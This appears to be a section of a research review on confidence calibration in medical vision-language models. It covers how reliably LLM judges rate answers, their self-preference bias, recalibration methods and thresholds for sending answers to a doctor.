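A separate judge might lack information the answering model has about whether it was guessing. On text tasks, the answering model's advantage seems small or absent. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models predict whether the answers of five models were correct, and the models weren't consistently better at predicting their own. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected yes/no confidence judgments from 20 models, then asked one typical model per benchmark for 20 judgments on each question. In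 all but one case, the average judgment across models predicted the typical model's correctness better than its own repeated judgments did. A likely explanation is that stated confidence mostly tracks how hard a question looks, which other models can assess too. Xie and colleagues found useful information in models' internal activations, but the stated ratings reflected little of it.

A separate judge often works from a caption instead of the image, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the answering model from similar training data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of how researchers use such judges, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written text because neither model can recognize the errors in it.

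### Repeated questioning followed by a second score

The closest experiment on medical images is in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*. A vision-language model answers a closed question and rates its confidence, after a warning that it will be punished for a confident mistake. A follow-up message then challenges the answer, asks for an explanation, or both. A second model, Llama-3 8B, receives the question, the answer, the confidence rating and the reply to the follow-up, and gives a new confidence rating. The paper calls this second model the expert, but it is a small general-purpose text model that doesn't receive the image.

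The results cover 1,179 questions from three datasets:

| Answering model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, after the expert | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, after the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Molmo | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.593 |

The expected calibration error fell by 40% on average, but the new scores were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. For MedVLM-R1, asking for three guesses with probabilities gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.608) without any expert.

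The paper itself never removes the expert while keeping the follow-up questions, as one of its reviewers pointed out. The reply in the published reviews of *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* fills part of the gap, with results for LLaVA-NeXT on VQA-RAD:

| Questioning | ECE without the expert | ECE with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.411 | 0.192 |
| Explanation | 0.362 | 0.265 |
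| Warning and explanation | 0.395 | 0.253 |

The ECE was 0.352 before any questioning, so questioning alone made calibration slightly worse. The whole improvement came from the expert's new score.

The expert seems to have improved calibration mostly by lowering scores in general, rather than by identifying wrong answers. The reply also reports a version with the warning but no follow-up questions. Its ECE was 0.236 for LLaVA-Med, 0.191 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.155 for Molmo, about as good as the full method, but its AUROC was near chance, at 0.50 to 0.53. (The expert presumably still rescored the answers in this version, because the same warning without the expert gave an ECE of 0.309 to 0.425.) Subtracting a fixed amount from every score might have worked as well, but the paper doesn't test this, nor does it have the answering model rescore its own answers. The experiment is decent evidence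 that a second scoring step helps calibration, but it doesn't show that a different model has to do the scoring.

### How closely judges match experts

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,041 expert judgments of medical answers in English and Chinese. Some questions came with photographs of skin conditions or wounds, but none involved radiology. For the English answers about photographs, doctors scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows how well two judges' scores correlated with the doctors' scores as the number of expert-written reference answers given to the judges varied.

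| Judge and dataset | 3 references | 2 references | 1 reference | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.380 | 0.390 | 0.422 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.443 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.383 | 0.354 | 0.316 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.371 | 0.293 | 0.248 | 0.193 |

Only the last column resembles rating an answer about a new patient, and there the correlations are weak even though the judges saw the photographs. Extra references helped with wounds but not reliably with skin, perhaps because the dermatologists' reference answers often differed from one another. Both judges are old, so newer ones may do better. Still, the correlations fell without references, so a judge's success at grading against a reference is poor evidence that it can rate confidence.

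GPT-4o also scored doctors' answers about wounds lower than its own. In English, the averages were 0.552 for the doctors and 0.615 for GPT-4o, although human experts rated the doctors' answers higher. Self-preference could explain this, but so could the uneven comparison, since GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' answers had only two. A simple measure of word overlap, which self-preference can't affect, also scored GPT-4o's answers slightly higher.

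### Preference for their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran a better test on text. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the measure of self-preference is

$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

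where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the other seven. Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means that the model ranks its own answer better than the others do. Good writing alone can't produce a positive value, because all eight judges rank the same answer.

All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly the gap between second place and fifth. The average was lowest for radiology questions, at 0.91 places, but the differences between specialties could easily be due to chance.

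The bias appeared even when the names were hidden, and showing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. A model may use the same medical beliefs to write an answer and to judge it, which is as harmful to confidence ratings as favoritism. If it wrongly treats a drug as the right treatment, it will recommend the drug and then prefer answers that recommend it.

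The judges also ranked longer answers higher, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Using a separate judge doesn't remove this bias, and a confident mistake can be long and well written. Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished their physician review, so it isn't known how often a model was right to rank its own answer higher.

Scores are harder to interpret than ranks because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. *CLExEval* (2026), which tests clinical reasoning, found that the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave its own work an average score of 0.882, while other models gave it 0.786. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.907 and 0.856. Medical training therefore doesn't guarantee a more neutral judge, but part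 of either gap could arise because the model scores all work generously, including its own.

The same caveat applies to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Four of five models marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, judges also favored a different model from their own family, by 4 to 12 points. A judge from the same family as the answering model may therefore be less independent than it seems.

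### Where agreement with clinicians hides missed harm

Philipp and colleagues built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German exam-style questions with five model answers each. Ten physicians and nine model judges marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On 200 questions that every physician rated, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority view. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the majority view of the other nine.

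The agreement is impressive, but the judge had a reference answer and never abstained. GPT-5.4 Mini, the second-best judge, never abstained either. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, with the median rate rising from 2.7% to 13.7%. A system that sent answers to a doctor only when the judge abstained would miss every mistake made by these two judges.

High agreement is also easy to get when harm is rare. If 4 of 100 answers are harmful, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with clinicians 96% of the time, but it misses every harmful answer and has a kappa of 0. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) had this problem. It compared five open models with medically trained annotators on 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models were 93% to 97% accurate at spotting inappropriate or incorrect content, but Diekmann and colleagues warn that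 such content was too rare to show whether the models could detect it. Accuracy on the extent of possible harm ranged from 41% to 91%. Two of the models, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, had identical accuracy on all eight measures. Unless the table contains a mistake, both may have given nearly every answer the most common label.

The judges did much better on 35 false answers that ChatGPT had written to sound plausible. They missed only one, a claim that Kyasanur Forest disease can spread through unpasteurized milk. This shows that they can recognize false statements, but not whether they can detect a missing warning. In radiology too, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges had particular difficulty counting multiple omissions in a report, even though their overall scores correlated with experts' scores.

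Clinicians often disagree about safety, so matching a clinician on safety is a low standard for a judge. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured agreement on which of two answers was safer. Kappa was 0.311 between the judge and clinicians and 0.306 between clinicians. On the other criteria, kappa between the judge and clinicians was 0.574 to 0.606.

A more useful figure is the share of known failures that the judge passes. In *CLExEval*, even the best judge passed nearly half of the answers that were failures by consensus. Judges can also be too strict. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found the lowest agreement on clinical safety, where the judges tended to be stricter than the clinicians.

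### Repeatable, agreed and correct

"Reliable" can mean that a judge repeats its score, that different judges agree, or that the scores match the truth. In this invented example, two judges are swayed by how well an answer is written:

| Answer | Writing | Correct? | Judge A, first run | Judge A, second run | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polished | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Polished | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
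| 3 | Plain | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Plain | No | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Awkward | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Awkward | No | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Neither judge distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 for Judge A and 0.44 for Judge B. Their scores were still consistent. Judge A gave each answer the same score every time it rated it, and the two judges agreed on five of the six answers.

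Real models can be just as consistent without being right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 the same 48 difficult science questions ten times each. On average, 94% of its answers to a question agreed, but its most common answer was right for only 58% of the questions.

Agreement between judges is better evidence that an answer is right if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of wrong answers, but if they make the same mistakes, both will accept 20%. Panels of judges haven't done much better than single judges. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination and found a panel of five with a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They chose the panel using the same questions they tested it on, so even this tiny gain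 may be overstated. In *MeditronFO*, a majority vote of three judges also did about as well as a single judge.

### When a judge decides which answers are correct

Many calibration figures for open questions also depend on how accurately a model grades the answers. Byun and colleagues had three models grade the same 500 answers. Their chosen grader, Qwen3-4B, agreed with GPT-5 on 92.2% of them, but mostly on answers that both rejected. Qwen3-4B accepted 64 answers and GPT-5 accepted 45, with only 35 in common. A third grader, Qwen3-30B, accepted 86, so the choice of grader could nearly double the measured accuracy.

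The larger model wasn't necessarily the better grader. In the sample that a human expert checked, GPT-5 rejected 34 of the 77 answers that the expert accepted. Qwen3-30B rejected only 3 of those 77, but accepted 12 of the 48 that the expert rejected.

Strict grading can make a well-calibrated model seem overconfident. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are correct. In the expert's sample, Qwen3-4B accepted 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, it would mark about 63 of the 100 as correct, and the answering model would seem overconfident by about 17 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the sample contained an unusual number of difficult cases.

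Grading mistakes also affect discrimination. If they have nothing to do with the confidence scores, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

where $a$ is the share of accepted answers that are really correct and $b$ is the share of rejected answers that are really incorrect. With the numbers above, $a$ is 0.96 and $b$ is 0.47, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.63. Some of the weak discrimination on open questions could therefore come from the grader.

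Closed questions largely avoid this problem. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as its grader and estimates an error rate of 0.18% on these questions. On open questions, the grader agreed with one of the paper's authors on 96.5% of 200 answers, but no clinician checked the labels. *GRASP* (2026) had two physicians label 200 pairs of answers and references. Its grader matched them on 168 of the 179 pairs where the physicians agreed, and most of its errors concerned how specific an answer had to be. This result may somewhat overstate the grader's accuracy, because known grading errors were already on a blocklist before the check. *SPARC-Rad* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in radiology, adds human review for ambiguous answers, especially about left and right or the position of a device.

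If the grader and the confidence rater come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes. Both might give high scores to the same well-written wrong answers, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

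## Can unreliable ratings be corrected?

Bad calibration is usually easy to correct with a hundred or more answers already marked right or wrong. Bad discrimination is much harder to correct, because adjusting the ratings doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. Correcting it requires either new information, from more queries to the model or from its internals, or training that changes the model's ratings.

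### Fitting scores to observed accuracy

Recalibration converts raw scores into probabilities by fitting them to answers whose correctness is known. The simplest version replaces each score with the share of answers with that score that were correct. In the worked example with 100 answers, a 5 becomes 80% instead of 100%, and a 1 becomes 20% instead of 0%. On those same answers, ECE falls from 0.15 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.198, while AUROC stays at 0.729.

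Even random scores would reach an ECE of 0 this way, so a real test needs new answers. Suppose the same judge rates another 100 answers, with the results in the last column:

| Score | Answers in each set | Accuracy, first set | Platt scaling, fitted to first set | Accuracy, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
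| 2 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Using the first set's accuracies as probabilities gives an ECE of 0.07 on the new set, much better than the 0.17 that the original formula, $(s-1)/4$, gives on the same answers. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because an observed accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points when it is based on only ten answers.

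Histogram binning replaces scores with observed accuracies. On a percentage scale, it first divides the scores into ranges, such as 80 to 90, then gives every answer in a range the same probability.

Isotonic regression adds the rule that a higher score cannot get a lower probability, and it merges neighboring scores that break this rule. In the new set, answers rated 2 were right less often than answers rated 1, so isotonic regression fitted to that set would give both scores a probability of 5/20, or 25%.

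Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \sigma(a c + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $c$ is the raw confidence between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to the first set gives $a = 2.79$ and $b = -1.51$. These values produce the probabilities in the table and an ECE of 0.06 on the new set. Two numbers are easier to estimate from a small sample than a separate probability for every score, but the curve fits badly if accuracy doesn't rise smoothly with the score.

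Byun and colleagues tested these methods on medical images by fitting them on four fifths of the questions and evaluating them on the rest, and they repeated this five times. The table shows average results for the stated confidence of three mid-sized models, including adaptive calibration error.

| Measure | Before | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, yes/no questions | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
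| ECE, open questions | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Adaptive error, yes/no questions | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Adaptive error, open questions | 0.418 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

For comparison, the best prompt on open questions, which asked for three guesses with probabilities, only got the ECE down to 0.356.

Neither method noticeably improved the ranking. Histogram binning can make it worse, because it gives the same score to answers that had different scores. On open questions, it lowered the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence from 0.710 to 0.674.

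In the extreme case, Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence was 1.00 on every yes/no question in SLAKE. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.197 to 0.000 by giving every answer a confidence of about 80%, but the AUROC was still 0.500.

### A second input from an altered image

Byun and colleagues add a second input to the Platt formula so that it can change the order of the answers. This input is a score for how likely an answer is to be a hallucination (an answer that the image doesn't support). They call the method hallucination-aware calibration (HAC).

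The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered version that keeps the medical content. A program groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets and computes an entropy. A high value suggests that the answer doesn't rest firmly on the image. If $h$ is this value and $c$ is the original confidence, the new probability is

$$p = \sigma(a c + b h + d)$$

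with $a$, $b$ and $d$ fitted to labeled answers. In all 160 fits, $b$ came out negative or zero, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence.

For Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on open questions, the average fitted values were $a = 12.9$, $b = -0.79$ and $d = -11.3$. With these values, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 72% if the hallucination score $h$ is 0 and 54% if $h$ is 1. A stated 90% with $h = 0$ becomes 58%, so it ranks above the 95% answer with $h = 1$, a change in order that Platt scaling alone could not produce.

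HAC raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models. The gain was 7.3 points on open questions, and 10.1 when the original confidence on those questions was a stated percentage. Calibration was about as good as with ordinary Platt scaling. Han and colleagues' Top Weighted Score also combines repeated answers with stated confidence, but it uses a fixed multiplication instead of fitted weights.

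The hallucination score was much less useful on yes/no questions, and the AUROC for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence fell slightly, from 0.558 to 0.547. The gap between the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" was a better second input for these questions. Used with the confidence from repeated answers, it gave Qwen3-VL-8B an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.639 for the hallucination score, although calibration was worse for two of the three models tested. Using this gap requires access to token probabilities.

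The 20 extra generations add some computation, but not much when answers are short. They took 48 output tokens per yes/no question and 162 per open question, and they can run in parallel. Labeling also takes little work. As few as 10 to 25 labeled answers brought most of the benefit, and results leveled off at roughly 100 to 200.

### Mixing stated confidence with token probability

Raiaan and Fahad (2026), in *EVADE*, combine two signals that the model already produces:

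$$c = \lambda c_v + (1 - \lambda) c_p$$

Here $c_v$ is the stated confidence and $c_p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, $c_p$ is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.60$. If the stated confidence is 95% and the two measures are weighted equally, the mix is 77.5%.

The model needs no training, but choosing $\lambda$ requires labeled questions. Raiaan and Fahad don't report the value they chose or test the mix on its own, so we don't know how much the mix helps.

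The mix is the first step of EVADE. When confidence is too low, the model picks the region of the image that matters most and answers again from an enlarged crop. If the two answers agree, the system keeps the higher confidence. If they disagree, the model answers a third time from both views, and the system can also decline to answer.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the whole procedure lowered the ECE from 0.241 to 0.184 on VQA-RAD, from 0.393 to 0.282 on SLAKE and from 0.317 to 0.173 on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. The procedure used about two model calls per question. Accuracy didn't change significantly, although on SLAKE the system answered only 85% of the questions and got 66.9% of those right, while the plain model answered all of them and got 70.7% right.

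The SLAKE results suggest why keeping the higher of two confidence scores would help even an overconfident model. When the researchers discarded low-confidence answers, the 46% that remained were right only 59.6% of the time, which implies that the discarded answers were right about 80% of the time. Since the low-confidence answers were right more often, raising some of their scores would have improved the ratings.

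The zoom seems to have contributed little. Replacing the model's chosen region with a random crop gave an ECE of 0.275 on SLAKE, slightly better than the full method. Removing the agreement check raised the ECE to 0.320 on SLAKE and 0.197 on VQA-RAD but made no real difference on PathVQA.

### Training with the image blacked out

Senoglu and colleagues change the model instead of its scores. They start with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, a large collection covering many kinds of medical image, and create four versions of each. The image is either the original or solid black. The answer options are either the originals or a shuffled set with new wrong options taken from similar questions. The model answers each version ten times, giving 160,000 answers in all, and the share it gets right becomes its target confidence.

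Training then minimizes a weighted sum of four penalties:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{Brier}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

- $L_{\text{Brier}}$ is the squared difference between the confidence and the share of correct answers.
- $L_{\text{anchor}}$ is the squared distance of the confidence from 0.5, which discourages extreme ratings.
- $L_{\text{align}}$ compares two versions of a question. If the model is right 90% of the time with the image and 30% without it, its confidence should be 60 points higher with the image.
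- $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes changes in the probabilities of the answer's tokens, to preserve the model's ability to answer.

The number of parameters adjusted in training is less than 0.1% of the number in the model. The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B when this training used only OmniMedVQA.

| Test set | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
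| OmniMedVQA | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 70.5% → 80.5% |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 45.5% → 46.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 23.8% → 23.4% |

The average ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155, but it rose on the dataset used for training because the model had become underconfident. Its mean confidence on OmniMedVQA, calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers, was about 64%, while its accuracy was 80.5%.

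The anchor probably explains much of this. For MedGemma, $\lambda$ was 0.2, so the anchor had four times the weight of the Brier penalty. With only those two penalties, the best confidence for an answer with success rate $q$ would be $0.2q + 0.8 \times 0.5$, which is only 60% even when the model is always right. The alignment penalty spreads the ratings out again. Without it, AUROC on OmniMedVQA was 0.736 instead of 0.926.

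Such a model would be a good candidate for Platt scaling, since its ratings rank the answers very well and are just too low. Senoglu and colleagues don't test this combination.

The excellent ranking doesn't carry over to new datasets, though. After training on PMC-VQA instead, MedGemma had an AUROC of 0.728 on OmniMedVQA, better than the untrained model's 0.628 but far below 0.926. On MedXpertQA, the hardest dataset, its ranking stayed at chance level. Its Brier score there was 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.25 from rating every answer 50%, so the large drop in ECE may mostly reflect ratings moving toward the middle of the scale.

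Results were similar for Qwen2-VL-7B. Its average ECE fell from 0.558 to 0.169, and its average AUROC rose from 0.528 to 0.691. For both models, accuracy on the unseen datasets stayed within a percentage point of the original. This required the $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalty; without it, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA dropped to 31.3%.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence in radiology reports

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConRad, which applies the idea to longer text. MedGemma-4B writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report and rates its confidence in that section from 0 to 10. ConRad trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same input and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards.

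The reward depends on the confidence $p$ and a quality score $s$ between 0 and 1. GREEN, a language model judge, assigns $s$ by comparing the report with the radiologist's.

$$R = 100\,[\,s \ln p + (1 - s)\ln(1 - p)\,]$$

The reward is highest when the confidence $p$ equals the report's quality $s$, so overstating confidence lowers it. For a report with a quality of 0.3, the reward is −61 at a confidence of 0.3 and −164 at a confidence of 0.9. Only the tokens that express confidence count in training, so the model can't raise its reward by changing the report.

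A confidence of 3 out of 10 from this model is therefore a predicted quality grade of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is correct.

Training on 3,000 examples from the MIMIC-CXR dataset reduced the ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 and raised the correlation between confidence and quality from 0.136 to 0.431. A small network that predicts quality from the model's internals did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.372.

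Training hardly affected the quality of the reports, which went from 0.257 to 0.252. Asking for a confidence score had a bigger effect, since the same model averaged 0.283 when it wrote only the report.

In a second version, the model rates each sentence, and the reward depends on whether the reference report supports that sentence. With 1,500 training examples, ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. The ratings were still too high at the top of the scale. The reference reports supported only about 64% of the 53 sentences rated 10.

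Bani-Harouni and colleagues also had three raters score every sentence in 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' average rose from 0.069 before training to 0.268 after. With so few reports, 0.268 is barely distinguishable from zero, so the result is weak evidence that the ratings match clinicians' judgment.

### Learning confidence separately from answering

DualRead, the method from Xie and colleagues that reads a model's internal activations, trains answering and confidence estimation separately. They first trained two small models on SLAKE's 4,919 training questions, rewarding correct, properly formatted answers. This raised accuracy on the test questions from 44% to 64% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 48% to 68% for MedGemma-1.5-4B. They then froze both models so that learning to estimate confidence couldn't change any answers.

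Next, small networks learned to predict whether each answer was right. One uses the language model's activations from just before the response starts, when the model has processed only the image and the question. The others use activations from after the answer is complete, including those for the parts of the image that most resemble the answer. DualRead calibrates the two estimates separately by dividing each one's log-odds by a fitted constant, then averages the results. For example, calibrated estimates of 90% and 60% combine to 79%.

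| | Qwen3-VL-2B, stated | Qwen3-VL-2B, DualRead | MedGemma-1.5-4B, stated | MedGemma-1.5-4B, DualRead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, SLAKE | 0.359 | 0.031 | 0.229 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, SLAKE | 0.535 | 0.952 | 0.506 | 0.947 |
| AUROC, average of six other datasets | 0.507 | 0.666 | 0.502 | 0.647 |

The SLAKE results are the best in this group of studies, but most of the advantage disappears on other datasets. A simpler method that uses one activation from a middle layer did better on those datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.687. For MedGemma on OmniMedVQA, DualRead made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.376 compared with 0.234 for stated confidence.

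Even the better results on new data may come from an easy cue, which is whether a question is closed or open. On VQA-RAD, DualRead's AUROC was about 0.73 for Qwen and 0.75 for MedGemma. Qwen got 64% of the closed questions right but only 16% of the open ones. A rater that gave all closed questions one high score and all open questions one low score would have an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen and 0.77 for MedGemma. On the open questions alone, DualRead's AUROC for Qwen was 0.554. On SLAKE, question type alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.66 for Qwen, so DualRead had clearly learned more than question type there.

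Xie and colleagues argue that training a model to answer and state its confidence at the same time can interfere with answering. The evidence is mixed, because one joint method left Qwen with an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 63.9% when only answers earned rewards, but another reached 64.0%. The stronger argument for DualRead is that it ranked SLAKE answers much better than either joint method, whose AUROCs for Qwen were 0.822 and 0.789.

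### Access, labels and other hospitals' images

| Method | What it improved | Access needed | Labeled data | Test on datasets not used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling and similar | Calibration | Scores only | Answers marked right or wrong | Not for Platt scaling alone |
| HAC | Calibration; discrimination, mainly on open questions | Repeated answers, with an altered image | About 100 to 200 answers | Yes, among three public datasets |
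| EVADE | Calibration; discrimination, clearly only on SLAKE | Token probabilities | A development set | None reported |
| Training with black images | Average calibration and discrimination | Model weights | 4,000 questions | Yes, two datasets |
| ConRad | Calibration; discrimination modestly | Model weights | 3,000 reports, or 1,500 for sentence ratings | Yes, one dataset |
| DualRead | Calibration, discrimination and grounding on SLAKE | Internal activations | 4,919 questions | Yes, six datasets |

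Grounding is the hardest property to assess from these studies. Only Xie and colleagues measured whether confidence falls when another patient's image makes the answer wrong. DualRead's CCG-AUC averaged 0.62 to 0.63 on three of the other datasets, compared with about 0.8 on SLAKE. HAC and the training with black images both use altered images, which should encourage grounding, but neither study tested its ratings with swapped images.

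All of these methods correct a model's confidence in its own output, and none of the studies corrected the scores of a separate judge. Recalibration should also work for a separate judge, since it needs only the scores and some labeled answers. It's the only option in the table for a commercial judge that returns only a number from 1 to 5. HAC's hallucination score could be a second input if the answering model can be questioned repeatedly.

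Public datasets often mix images from many sources, so a test on a new dataset isn't necessarily a test on a new hospital. ConRad has the clearest test on a new hospital. Its training X-rays came from a hospital in Boston, and its ECE on X-rays from Indiana was 0.034, compared with 0.310 before training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't report whether the ratings also ranked the Indiana reports well. Byun and colleagues found that HAC worked about as well when they fitted it on one public dataset and tested it on another.

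Recalibration can still fail at a new hospital if the cases there are harder. In the worked example, the judge gave a 5 to 53% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, and 60% of all answers were correct. Suppose the judge behaves the same way at another hospital, where only 40% of the answers are correct. A score of 5 would then mean a probability of

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.533}{0.4 \times 0.533 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.64$$

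instead of 0.80. The AUROC would be unchanged, so a check of ranking alone wouldn't reveal the problem. The second hospital would need to label some of its own answers and refit the scores.

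## When can a rating decide whether to accept an answer?

A threshold turns a rating into a decision. Answers that reach it go out without a check, and the rest go to a doctor. A lower threshold saves more of the doctor's time but releases more wrong answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, so even perfect calibration doesn't determine it.

### The cost of a missed finding

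For the 100 answers in the worked example, the options are:

| Scores accepted | Answers accepted | Errors released | Error rate | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 28 |
| 4 and 5 | 70 | 20 | 29% | 10 |
| 3 to 5 | 80 | 25 | 31% | 5 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0 |

Suppose that a doctor's check catches every error, and that a released error costs as much as $C$ checks. Releasing an answer is then worthwhile if its probability $p$ of being correct satisfies

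$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

If an error is as bad as 2.2 checks, the system should release an answer only when its probability of being correct is above 55%. That includes answers with a 4, which are right 60% of the time, but not those with a 3. If an error is as bad as three checks, the threshold is 67%, and only answers with a 5 meet it. At ten checks the threshold is 90%, and none of this judge's scores is that reliable. Checking all 100 answers would then take 100 checks, while releasing the 5s would be equivalent to 140 checks (80 for the errors and 60 for checking the rest).

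One wrong answer to a question can also do more harm than another. A wrong "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" could send a patient home with a collapsed lung, while a wrong "yes" would probably lead to a second look. If a wrong "no" is as bad as 50 checks and a wrong "yes" is as bad as 4, a "no" needs a 98% probability of being correct and a "yes" only 75%. A 5 from this judge would be enough to release a "yes" but not a "no", assuming that it is equally accurate for both. AMANDA uses the same threshold of 3 for both answers.

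### Stopping a consultation at a threshold

A system can also use a confidence threshold to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Ren and colleagues tested this in simulated text-only consultations. A language model questioned a virtual patient until its confidence in a diagnosis passed a preset threshold, then gave the diagnosis.

| Source of the confidence | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
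|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.20 | 24% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 18.00 | 30% |
| Plain self-rating | 25.04 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.84 | 36% |

MedConf was as accurate as the plain self-rating, and its consultations were 29% shorter. The published figures are consistent with a trial of 50 consultations per method. If the trial was that size, the gap between 30% and 36% is a difference of three patients, and even the gap between 24% and 36% could be partly due to chance.

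Ren and colleagues don't give the threshold, which matters because the methods' scores were high at different points in a consultation. Average token probability tended to be high early, while the plain self-rating became high only after the patient had revealed a lot. Token probability might have done better with a higher threshold, so a fairer comparison would vary the threshold for each method and plot accuracy against consultation length.

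Passing the threshold also did not ensure a correct diagnosis, since 64% of the diagnoses were wrong even with MedConf. Part of the problem may be that repeated checks give a wrong diagnosis several chances to pass. If it has a 10% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has a 57% chance of passing at least one of eight. A threshold tested on single ratings can therefore let through more errors when a system applies it after every new piece of evidence. It is safer to test the threshold on whole consultations, each labeled by whether the final diagnosis was right.

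### Certifying an error rate with labeled cases

An error rate measured on a few dozen answers can easily be too low by chance. To allow for this, one can calculate an upper bound. If $k$ of $n$ accepted answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate $U$ at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It requires a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the labels.

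| Accepted answers | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 20% | 33% |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 24% |
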